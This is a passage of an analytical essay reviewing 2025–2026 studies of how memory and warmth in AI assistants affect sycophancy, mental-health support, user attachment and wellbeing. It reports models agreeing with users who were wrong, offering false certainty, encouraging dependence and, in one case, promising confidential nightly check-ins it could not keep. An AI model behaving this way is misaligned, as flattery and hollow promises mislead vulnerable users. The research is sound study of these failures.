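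An assistant that forgets has less to do over ten weeks than the companion, but its task in any one hour may be larger and more urgent. Joan can notice something one Thursday, say nothing, and see how Ruth looks the following week. An emergency doctor can't wait like that because she doesn't expect to see the patient again, so she tells him what to watch for and writes to his regular doctor. A system that forgets is in her position every time. If it leaves a worry for later, the worry is lost, so it should be more willing than a friend to raise it now. It should also encourage the user to take the worry to someone who will remember it, such as a friend or a doctor.

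Whether an assistant without memory must say that it won't remember depends on what the user is likely to assume. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need to know. But a fiduciary's duty of candour requires the developer to disclose facts that users need to protect themselves, and Lange's objection to promises that a developer won't honour applies to small promises too. "Let me know how it goes" suggests that the assistant will remember what "it" was. The assistant should either avoid such phrases or add that the user will have to explain again. It should also say that it won't remember when a user shows that she is relying on it to do so, for example by asking it to check on her tomorrow or by referring to what she told it last week.

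A notice about memory at sign-up would probably not be enough. Lange argues that warning new users about flattery fails because people forget the warning or assume it doesn't apply to the current conversation. Users would likely do the same with a warning about memory, especially when they are upset.

An assistant that remembers only some things is the most likely to give users a false impression of what it tracks. A user who has to introduce herself every time soon learns that it keeps no record of her. But a user whose assistant recalls her job title and her preference for short emails may reasonably assume that it also remembers her sleepless nights and would say something if they seemed to be getting worse. If the developer has kept health information out of its memory, it will do neither. She needs to know this, preferably when she mentions that she was awake until three.

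## Tests of how memory changes an assistant's behaviour

The case for expecting more of an assistant that remembers depends on the model using its memory well. Joan can tell that Ruth is getting worse because she knows what Ruth was like before. A model with ten weeks of notes in its context window may fail to make that comparison, and the notes may make some of its answers worse. Researchers can test this by asking the same model the same question with and without a user's history.

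### Taking the user's side

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran the experiment with real people's chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a study chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which the forum had decided that the writer did. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

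Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its replies. When the researchers added a memory profile, a software-generated summary of two weeks of a student's chats, the rate rose by 45 percentage points, to roughly 75%. The profile raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 36%, and by 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, from 73%. Giving these three models the full conversations raised their rates much less, by between 2 and 12 points.

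The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the history. In the two models they checked, the accuracy of the model's guess about a student's personality made no significant difference to how readily it agreed with her. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable after reading long conversations that contained nothing personal. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either the conversations or the profile. These details don't fit the idea that a model agrees more because it has grown fond of someone it knows.

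Knowing the user did affect the models' explanations in a second task, where two of the models explained government policies and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Access to a student's history brought a model's explanation closer to her views only to the extent that the model had worked out what they were.

The researchers had to build the memory profiles themselves because companies don't give outside testers usable access to their assistants' memory features. Bensal and colleagues came closer to commercial practice by testing three memory systems that developers can buy. In their standard test, a simulated user argued for a mistaken view and the assistant kindly corrected him. The assistant then answered a related question, given either the whole earlier chat or only the notes the memory system had kept. They counted how often it gave the user's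 wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly with no history.

The table gives the results for moral dilemmas, which came from a collection that leaves out controversial cases.

| Model | Full earlier chat | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
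| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on questions about science and medicine. With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2's figure rose from 1.5% to 4.3%, and that of Qwen 3.5, the worst-affected model, rose from 3.5% to 14.4%.

The full chat did little harm because it included the assistant's correction, which Mem0's notes mostly left out. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's later answers were almost the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user or argued firmly against him (43.7% against 42.1%). With Zep, whose notes seem to keep some of what the assistant said, firm disagreement cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. An accurate note of what a user believes can still mislead because it doesn't show that the assistant disagreed.

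Accurate notes had an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. When the simulated user had been right, Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to the correct answer on 87% of the moral questions it had first got wrong, though there were only about ten such questions.

Bensal and colleagues tested three fixes for Mem0, using GPT-5.2 and the moral dilemmas. A warning that the notes might record opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate from 41.0% to 26.5%, but lowered the score on a separate recall test by one percentage point. Having Mem0 take notes on the assistant's turns as well reduced the rate to 20.3%, but the notes tended to attribute the assistant's opinions to the user. Replacing the notes with a short prose summary of the conversation reduced the rate the most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved recall. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect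 them to get worse as a history grows.

These results bear on the developer more than on the model, because the developer chooses how the software takes notes, and changing that made the same model give far fewer wrong answers. A developer who has what Lange describes as a duty to know could hardly claim not to know about a fault this easy to test for.

### When a memory is relevant

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found far higher failure rates. The median failure rate was 97% on cases designed to provoke sycophancy through stored memories, and 53% on cases testing for cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search.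 The figures therefore show that nearly every model is vulnerable to such failures, but they give little indication of how often users encounter them.

A model could pass both sets by ignoring its memory, so Pulipaka and colleagues added a hundred cases in which a good answer needs it. GPT-5.2 failed least on the cases where using memory does harm, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best on those where it helps. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly treats relying on a stored preference as fine when someone wants a recommendation, but as sycophancy when the question calls for objective evidence.

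The woman in the ten-week example shows how hard relevance can be to judge. If the assistant mentions her sleepless nights while drafting her resignation letter, one reader will think it has brought up an irrelevant memory from another part of her life, and another will think it is paying attention as a friend would. Pulipaka's team exempts memories that are relevant across domains, but somebody still has to decide whether hers are. A developer that trains its model hard against leakage may also be training it not to make the connection that Joan would make.

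### Standards that slip within one conversation

History can also cause trouble without a memory system, since the whole of a long conversation stays in the context window. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles for 50 simulated patients and had each one talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. Each profile listed which replies would cross a line with that patient, such as guaranteeing that all would be well or acting as a therapist. In one version, the patient followed a plan that became steadily more demanding, and in the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the model had begun to give in.

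The models overstepped in 87% of the planned conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. On average, this took 9.2 turns in the planned conversations and 4.6 with the adaptive patient. About half the failures were false certainty, such as telling the user they would definitely be fine. In roughly a fifth, the model took on a professional role, and in about an eighth it encouraged the user to depend on it or treat it as the only one who understood.

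One patient was a newly sober father who distrusted the health system and wanted a private sponsor. Gemini told him that it couldn't message first or know when he had missed a check-in, but it still agreed to check-ins that would be "nightly, strict, and confidential". Joan could keep a promise like that herself, but Gemini's promise would depend on the company, which had promised him nothing.

"Drift" may be too strong a word, however. The patients pushed harder as the conversations went on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of a persistent patient. Even a model whose standards never changed would slip at least once in 88% of 20-turn conversations if it had a one-in-ten risk of slipping at every turn. The result for the user is much the same, but a model whose standards decline might need a fresh start or a reminder of its instructions, while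 one with a steady risk needs to be more reliable at every turn.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a gradual change. The researchers had five models reply to clients in transcripts of human counselling, where nobody was trying to make the model misbehave, and trained clinical reviewers marked samples of the replies. Between the first turn and the sixth, passages telling the client what to do roughly doubled. All five models also asked more closed questions and moved faster towards solutions. Good counselling usually aims to help people reach their own decisions, so this trend is worrying in a companion that talks to someone every day. But the researchers measured only the replies, not whether anyone became less able to cope alone.

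Newer models handle a crisis within a single conversation very well. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated cases of up to 20 turns. The cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and some involved no risk. An automated judge, which matched the clinicians' consensus on 94% of items, scored the conversations. Scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means asking the questions needed to understand it. Individual configurations ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 on exploring the risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score and Claude Fable 5 the highest on risk.

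So the models seldom misjudged what the simulated patients told them, but were less thorough about finding out the rest. That gap is awkward for anyone who hopes an assistant will behave like Joan, since people mostly expect her to ask. Each case was also a single episode, so the models had no earlier conversations to remember and no later ones in which to follow up.

### Following someone across sessions

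A model that has the earlier conversations may still draw the wrong conclusions from them. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of tests for harm caused by memory, includes two such failures among its mental-health risks. In the first, the assistant treats an early impression as a settled diagnosis. A user with a history of anxiety reports that he now barely sleeps, doesn't feel tired and talks very fast, and the assistant suggests more of the same coping strategies. In the second, the assistant uses its own past reassurance to play down symptoms that have since got worse. It might again tell a user who has woken up heavy and unmotivated for six weeks that such feelings pass.

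Testing whether software can track changes in a client's depression requires a known score for every session, which real counselling records rarely include. In *LongCounsel-8*, Li, He and Wu (2026) therefore simulated 7,749 courses of counselling, each with five sessions, and set the client's depression score before generating each session. They used the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where 10 is the usual cutoff for at least moderate depression. They then tested five existing methods of estimating the score from a transcript, some built on large language models.

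None of the methods estimated change better than a rule that assumes nobody changes. On the main dataset, that rule's estimates of change from one session to the next were off by 2.48 points on average, and the best method's by 2.71. Part of the reason is that an estimate of change is the difference between two estimates, so it carries the errors of both. If a method puts a client's score two points too low in March and two points too high in April, it shows a four-point rise, meaning worse depression, in someone who hasn't changed.

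The methods did better with changes of five points or more. Reading each session separately, they got the direction right 72% to 84% of the time. But they caught at most 40% of the times a client crossed the cutoff in either direction, which is when a clinician would most want to know.

Li and colleagues also gave two of the methods the client's earlier sessions. This reduced the average error in the estimated changes, but mainly because the methods now estimated little change at all. The share of large improvements that one method correctly recognised fell from 78% to 59%. Its accuracy on large worsening fell only from 75% to 71%, although it also caught fewer clients crossing into depression. Symptoms described months ago seem to keep the estimate high after the client has recovered. A companion with this fault would keep treating a user gently for a depression she no longer had, which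 she might reasonably find insulting.

These are specialised scoring methods, so the results don't establish what the best current assistants could do with the same transcripts. The task was also easier in one respect than the woman's case would be, because counselling clients talk about how they feel, whereas she mentioned her sleep while asking about a spreadsheet.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested what an assistant does after it learns of a crisis. They built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran each through 60 sessions with Gemma 4, using a memory system modelled on accounts of how commercial systems work. Halfway through, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The user then either never mentioned it again or came back to it up to three times, recovering, stuck, wavering, or claiming to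 be fine while still showing signs of distress. With variations in tone and health knowledge, this made 14,256 simulations, including a third with no crisis for comparison.

The assistant rarely gave harmful advice. Only about 2% of the relevant sessions contained anything on the clinicians' list of unproductive responses. It far more often left out support that the clinicians expected. When the user didn't bring up the crisis again, this happened in 83% of anxiety sessions, 61% of self-harm sessions and 59% of sessions about suicidal thoughts. The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to work out a next step. When users did bring up the crisis again, the omission rates fell to 67%, 38% and 31% respectively.

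It also tended to hurry people. After a crisis, 7.4% of its advice came too early for the user's state, compared with 2.3% in comparable calm stretches of the same conversations. For instance, it pressed long-term plans on someone who still needed immediate help. Users whose recovery had stalled got premature advice most often, at 18%. Friends make this mistake too, usually from impatience, and it is one reason people stop confiding in them.

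Min and colleagues warn against treating the omission figures as a case for constant checking-in. A user may have stopped mentioning a crisis because she doesn't want to discuss it, and an unprompted question could be a painful reminder. Their simulations can't show which users would have welcomed a question, because simulated users don't get better or worse as a result of what the assistant does. Each user also stated the crisis outright, so the assistant didn't have to detect anything subtle. Between them, the two projects test whether an assistant can track depression through counselling and respond to a crisis that the user has announced. Neither tests whether it would connect four passing remarks made during ten weeks of help with errands.

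### OpenAI's safety summaries

ChatGPT already includes the most direct attempt to use memory to protect users. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and said it wanted ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains how the company went about this.

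The method relies on what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. The system keeps them for a limited time, separately from the memory that personalises replies, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Suppose a user writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how to find a good home for her dog. The second request is harmless by itself, but with the note from Monday, ChatGPT could respond to the possibility that she is preparing for suicide. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to calm such conversations, withhold dangerous details and steer the user towards help.

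This memory is designed for rescue. Its role resembles that of the drinker who saw someone poison the glass, and it involves no claim of friendship with the user. It also avoids some of the privacy objections to watching for decline, since the notes are narrow and expire. But it covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The woman with the resignation letter has said nothing that would obviously call for a note, so the summaries would probably make no difference in her case.

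OpenAI tested the updates with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on conversations it had designed to be difficult. Across separate conversations, the model's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, it improved by 16% and 50% respectively. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

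OpenAI doesn't give the earlier system's rate of safe responses, so it is hard to know how good the results are. If "improved by 52%" means that safe responses became 1.52 times as common, the earlier rate can't have been above 66%, or the new rate would exceed 100%. In that case, a system that began at 30% would still fail more than half the time. If the figure means a rise of 52 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 48%. If it means that unsafe responses fell by 52%, the earlier rate could have been almost anything.

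The company also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, which would be reassuring, or that five in six scored 5 and one in six scored 1. The difference matters because a false note that a user has threatened a colleague could change how ChatGPT treats that user in later chats, without the user knowing why.

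OpenAI also doesn't say how long "a limited time" is, what exactly triggers a summary, or how often the system writes one about a user who was never in danger. It doesn't say who or what gave the scores, or whether users can read and correct summaries about themselves. Some secrecy about triggers is defensible, since people who intend harm could learn to avoid them. It is much harder to see why the retention period should be secret. Users have an interest in knowing it when they decide what to confide, and on Lange's account the duty of candour would require the company to tell them.

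### How many warnings would be right

When a danger is rarer, a larger share of a detector's alerts are false, and signs of suicidal planning are much rarer than the one-in-a-hundred decline imagined earlier. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that such estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

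Take a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 would be in this group. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags nine in ten of them, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 99 in 100 of everyone else. Both figures are invented for illustration. The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of alerts that are correct is

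1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12.

About 12% of the alerts are correct, and the rest concern people who showed no such signs. For even half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would have to leave about 99.86% of unaffected users unflagged. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

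A company still has reason to act on its alerts. A flagged user in this example is about 80 times as likely as the average user to be planning suicide, and a one-in-eight chance of that is plainly worth a question. But the figure limits the kind of action an alert can justify. Asking all 11,335 people whether they are safe would take a few seconds of most people's time, while sending the police to all of them would be a mistake in nearly 10,000 cases a week. Any duty to act on an alert alone is therefore mostly a duty to ask. More drastic action needs stronger evidence, which the person's answer may provide.

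Memory can make a larger share of the detector's alerts correct by narrowing the group of users it is applied to. Suppose that one in twenty of the users who spoke of suicide last month show signs of planning this week (another invented figure). Among 10,000 such users, the same detector would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 95, so 83% of its alerts would be right. This is the best argument for something like a safety summary, because the same ambiguous message is much stronger evidence when it comes from someone with that history. The summary's accuracy matters so much for the same reason, since a false note puts a user in the high-risk group by mistake, and the system then treats her ordinary messages as stronger evidence of risk.

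Even when an alert is correct, experts often disagree about whether the reply is good. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time when they judged whether the model's responses to serious mental-health conversations were desirable. A developer therefore can't fairly be held to a standard of always giving the right reply.

The detector in the example also misses 150 people in every million, all of whom have given explicit signs. The 0.15% doesn't include someone whose decline shows only in skipped dinners and a cancelled birthday. A company can truthfully tell users that its assistant sometimes picks up on danger, but if it lets them believe the assistant will notice when they are in trouble, some may stop making sure that a person would notice.

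## Studies that follow users for weeks or months

If an assistant's history with a user creates obligations, whatever creates them should grow with that history. Under the theories whose conditions a companion product comes closest to meeting, obligations arise from what the user confides, how much she relies on the product and how easily it could hurt her. Researchers can measure all three, at least roughly, by having people talk to a chatbot repeatedly and questioning them along the way. The recent studies lasted between five days and four weeks, so even the longest covers less than half of the woman's ten weeks.

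### Confiding in an assistant that remembers

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, had 24 university students talk to a voice agent called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. The agent retrieved fragments of earlier conversations as it talked, and it opened every session after the first by referring to the previous one. After each session the students rated how familiar the agent felt, how comfortable they were opening up to it, how well it remembered them, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it. Only their comfort with opening up rose reliably, by 0.08 points a session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points by the tenth session.

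Feeling remembered seems to have made students more comfortable opening up. When a student rated the agent's memory one point higher, her comfort was 0.17 points higher in the next session, after adjusting for how comfortable she had already been. But after InteLLA forgot the name of one student's cat and asked the same questions again, the student gave up on building a relationship and began "treating it more as speaking practice".

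However, the students rated how well remembered they felt, which depends on more than the software. One of the two questions behind the memory score asked whether the agent understood them, and students who enjoyed one session rated the agent's memory higher in the next. Every student had the version with memory, so nobody knows whether they would have opened up as much to one without it.

The relationship also changed in jumps. Sumida and colleagues called a fall in a rating a crash if it was more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) below the average change between sessions, and an equally unusual rise a surge. Over 202 transitions between sessions, familiarity crashed 35 times and comfort with opening up 18 times. Enjoyment returned to its earlier level after 11 of its 21 crashes, and 21 of its 28 surges lasted.

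The researchers then tried to identify crashes from the students' words, voices and movements on video. For crashes in students' comfort with opening up, their software scored 0.07 when it included data from the session with the crash, no better than the score of about 0.09 expected from random guessing. It scored 0.20 when it used only the earlier sessions. Some crashes may therefore follow a gradual change in a student's usual manner, the kind of drift that Lange thinks developers must look for. But 18 crashes are few to learn from, and a crash here is a bad day with the agent, which may have nothing to do with how the student's life is going. Sumida and colleagues suggest that agents should prevent crashes and reinforce surges. Doing so could deepen a user's attachment whether or not it was good for her, so a developer with a duty of loyalty would need some evidence that she benefits.

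A study of an emotional support companion suggests that people can grow more used to an assistant while telling it less. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 adults a companion called PAIR for 14 days. The participants completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each. Every evening the software summarised the day in up to 150 words, including the user's corrections and which advice had worked, and used the summary in later sessions. Participants' opening accounts of what had happened to them shortened by 3.4% a day and were more than a third shorter by the last day. The average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

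Some participants wrote less because they had learned how much detail PAIR needed, and at least one did so because its advice had become repetitive. Message length is therefore a poor guide to trust. Shorter daily accounts still make it harder for an assistant with memory to detect a decline, because it has less to compare. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt did not become reliably more accurate over the two weeks, and 12 of the 19 participants said it had forgotten things they had told it.

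At least once, the companion made the sort of connection that people expect of Joan. One participant had told it about going straight home after work and feeling inactive, and about starting to go to a café instead. The companion later brought up the change and called it a good one. The participant did not have to announce a crisis to prompt this.

People also felt better after talking to PAIR. On a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant, their ratings rose by half a point on average, and by 1.9 points when they began the session anxious. Ratings fell slightly when people began in a very good mood. Moods at either extreme tend to move back towards normal anyway, and Quan and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would have happened without a conversation. The steady rate of use is not a sign of attachment, since participants were scheduled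 to check in daily and their payment depended on the days they completed.

### The trials that varied memory

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers need to randomly assign people to an assistant with or without it. Two large trials have done this.

The more recent study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot started each day with no information about them. For another, it had a summary of the previous days' conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

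People felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each session, at the same rate in all three groups. Average closeness was 4.18 when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and 4.16 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This makes sense because the user remembers earlier conversations herself. Someone who tells a chatbot about her marriage on Monday still knows on Tuesday that she told it, so she may feel more at ease with it. The finding makes it harder for developers to argue that a system that forgets owes its users less. If obligations come from a user's reliance or vulnerability, as Goodin's principle implies, switching off memory may do little to reduce them.

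Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues used software to count personal disclosures in the messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session without memory and 0.25 with it, although both groups rated their conversations as similarly deep and intimate. In a task at the end, people who had used the chatbot with memory also accepted about half a suggestion more on average when an AI's suggestions were plausible, but no more when they were impossible. These analyses were exploratory and uncorrected for the number of comparisons, so either difference could be due to chance. If the difference in disclosure is real, it matters for partial entrustment, because users would be revealing more of their private lives to the developer without noticing.

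The other trial was much longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half used a version that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without summaries.

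Yet memory made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or to their emotional and social health after a month. It did shift their view of the AI 3 points out of 100 from tool towards friend, and raised their ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.5 points. Kirk and colleagues describe memory's effects overall as mostly null, with improvements in some signs of a closer relationship.

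Neither trial varied memory alone, because the models with memory were also instructed to use it. In the DeepMind trial, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice even after the first session, when it had nothing to remember. The instructions are the most likely cause. Jain and colleagues suspected that the instructions also caused the rise in sycophancy.

A bigger limitation is that both trials paid people to follow a set schedule. If memory creates attachment mainly by bringing users back more often, a trial in which everyone returns on schedule will miss the effect. Five days or four weeks of notes may also matter less than two years of them. Some contrary evidence comes from a real service, CareCall, which makes public-health check-in calls. A study that Quan and colleagues cite found that long-term memory in CareCall supported familiarity and fuller disclosure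 about health. Still, the trials give little support to the idea that memory by itself makes people attached to an assistant or reliant on it.

### Warmth and subject matter

The assistant's manner had larger effects. Kirk and colleagues adjusted it with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The settings ranged from a formal, distant manner to one in which the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, and to conversations about either emotional and personal matters or British politics.

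The table shows the effects in points on scales from 0 to 100. "Warm" covers the two settings that made the model seek a relationship, and "cold" covers the two that made it avoid one.

| Outcome | Warm instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
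| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Finding that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

Warmth made people feel understood, but the subject of the conversation had more effect on how much they relied on the model and confided in it. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing more than doubled. So reliance and comfort with sharing, two of the conditions the theories depend on, do grow over a month, at least in people who are talking about their own lives.

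In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over time, people in every group felt less understood but were sadder that the week's conversations were over. This sadness rose more steeply with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less. Having people discuss personal matters with a warm model, rather than politics with a cold one, led to one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people.

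People can also mistake an AI's warmth for memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. This is another reason to be careful with Sumida's results, since a student who reports feeling remembered may partly be responding to the agent's friendliness.

The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so it is hard to tell which part of warmth had these effects. On separate tests, which covered a slightly wider range of settings than the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. People may have felt understood partly because the model agreed with them. Either way, the developer chooses the tone, and may therefore be more responsible for a user's attachment to an assistant that keeps no notes but talks like a devoted friend than to a brisk one with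 a complete record of her life.

Ordinary assistants are fairly close to the level of warmth that had the strongest effects. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell at the extreme, where people seem to have found the model excessive. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between the unsteered version and the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

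### Whether people end up better or worse off

A month of conversations with a warm model did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but the emotional conversations may not have harmed anyone. Compared with participants in a parallel study who had only one conversation with the model, people who talked about politics for a month were better off, and those who talked about emotional topics were about the same. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

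The best-known evidence of harm comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

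The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on emotional dependence (on a scale of 1 to 5) and 0.03 points lower on loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4). The neutral voice had similar advantages. These benefits faded among people who used the chatbot most.

Heavier users also ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but becoming lonelier during the month could still have led people to talk more. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week, for example, will probably be lonelier by the fourth and may well talk to ChatGPT more in between. Loneliness and socialising both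 fell slightly during the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused these changes.

People randomly assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. A developer's design can therefore make people use a chatbot for longer. Memory might do the same, but this trial didn't vary it.

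The results of the two month-long trials seem to conflict on personal conversations. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned to personal topics became slightly less dependent than those with a free choice, while in the British trial, emotional topics increased reliance more than political ones. The comparison groups explain some of this, because people with a free choice could still talk about their feelings, whereas people assigned to politics were debating policy. The trials also measured different outcomes. Fang's measure of dependence covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Kirk's measure of reliance includes using information the AI gave, which a person can do without distress.

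In Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect on their interactions with friends and family, and those who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more humanlike. The study did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so these links may reflect existing differences between participants. The main measure also counted helpful and harmful effects together. In addition, people whom researchers assign to Replika may differ a good deal from those who seek it out and use it for years.

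Follow-up work in 2026 looked more closely at users' other relationships. One of five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel harder and less satisfying. Similarly, in the DeepMind trial, people in both the memory and no-memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice after five days of advice from a chatbot. People whose chatbot had used the questionnaire profile kept their earlier level of comfort with friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine, so it is less likely to take a friend's place.

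These findings are compatible with the lack of change in measured wellbeing. A person can score the same on a loneliness scale after three weeks and still have begun to find her friends tiring, and the harm from that might take a year to appear. Few studies last long enough to detect it. Quan and colleagues cite an analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones, though most of the trials followed participants for no more than eight weeks.

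### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Trials are a poor way to study rare and severe harm. Even a thousand paid volunteers may include nobody who would lose touch with reality, and a responsible researcher would stop the conversation if someone did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead started with people who had already come to harm.

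The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people. Some had answered a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that invited people to describe psychological harm from chatbots and upload their conversations. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, couldn't be easily processed or showed no signs of delusion. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the current ones.

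The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior, such as claiming that the chatbot was sentient or expressing suicidal thoughts. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's coding matched the majority judgment of human reviewers 78% of the time. It was much less reliable on some codes than others, so two researchers checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

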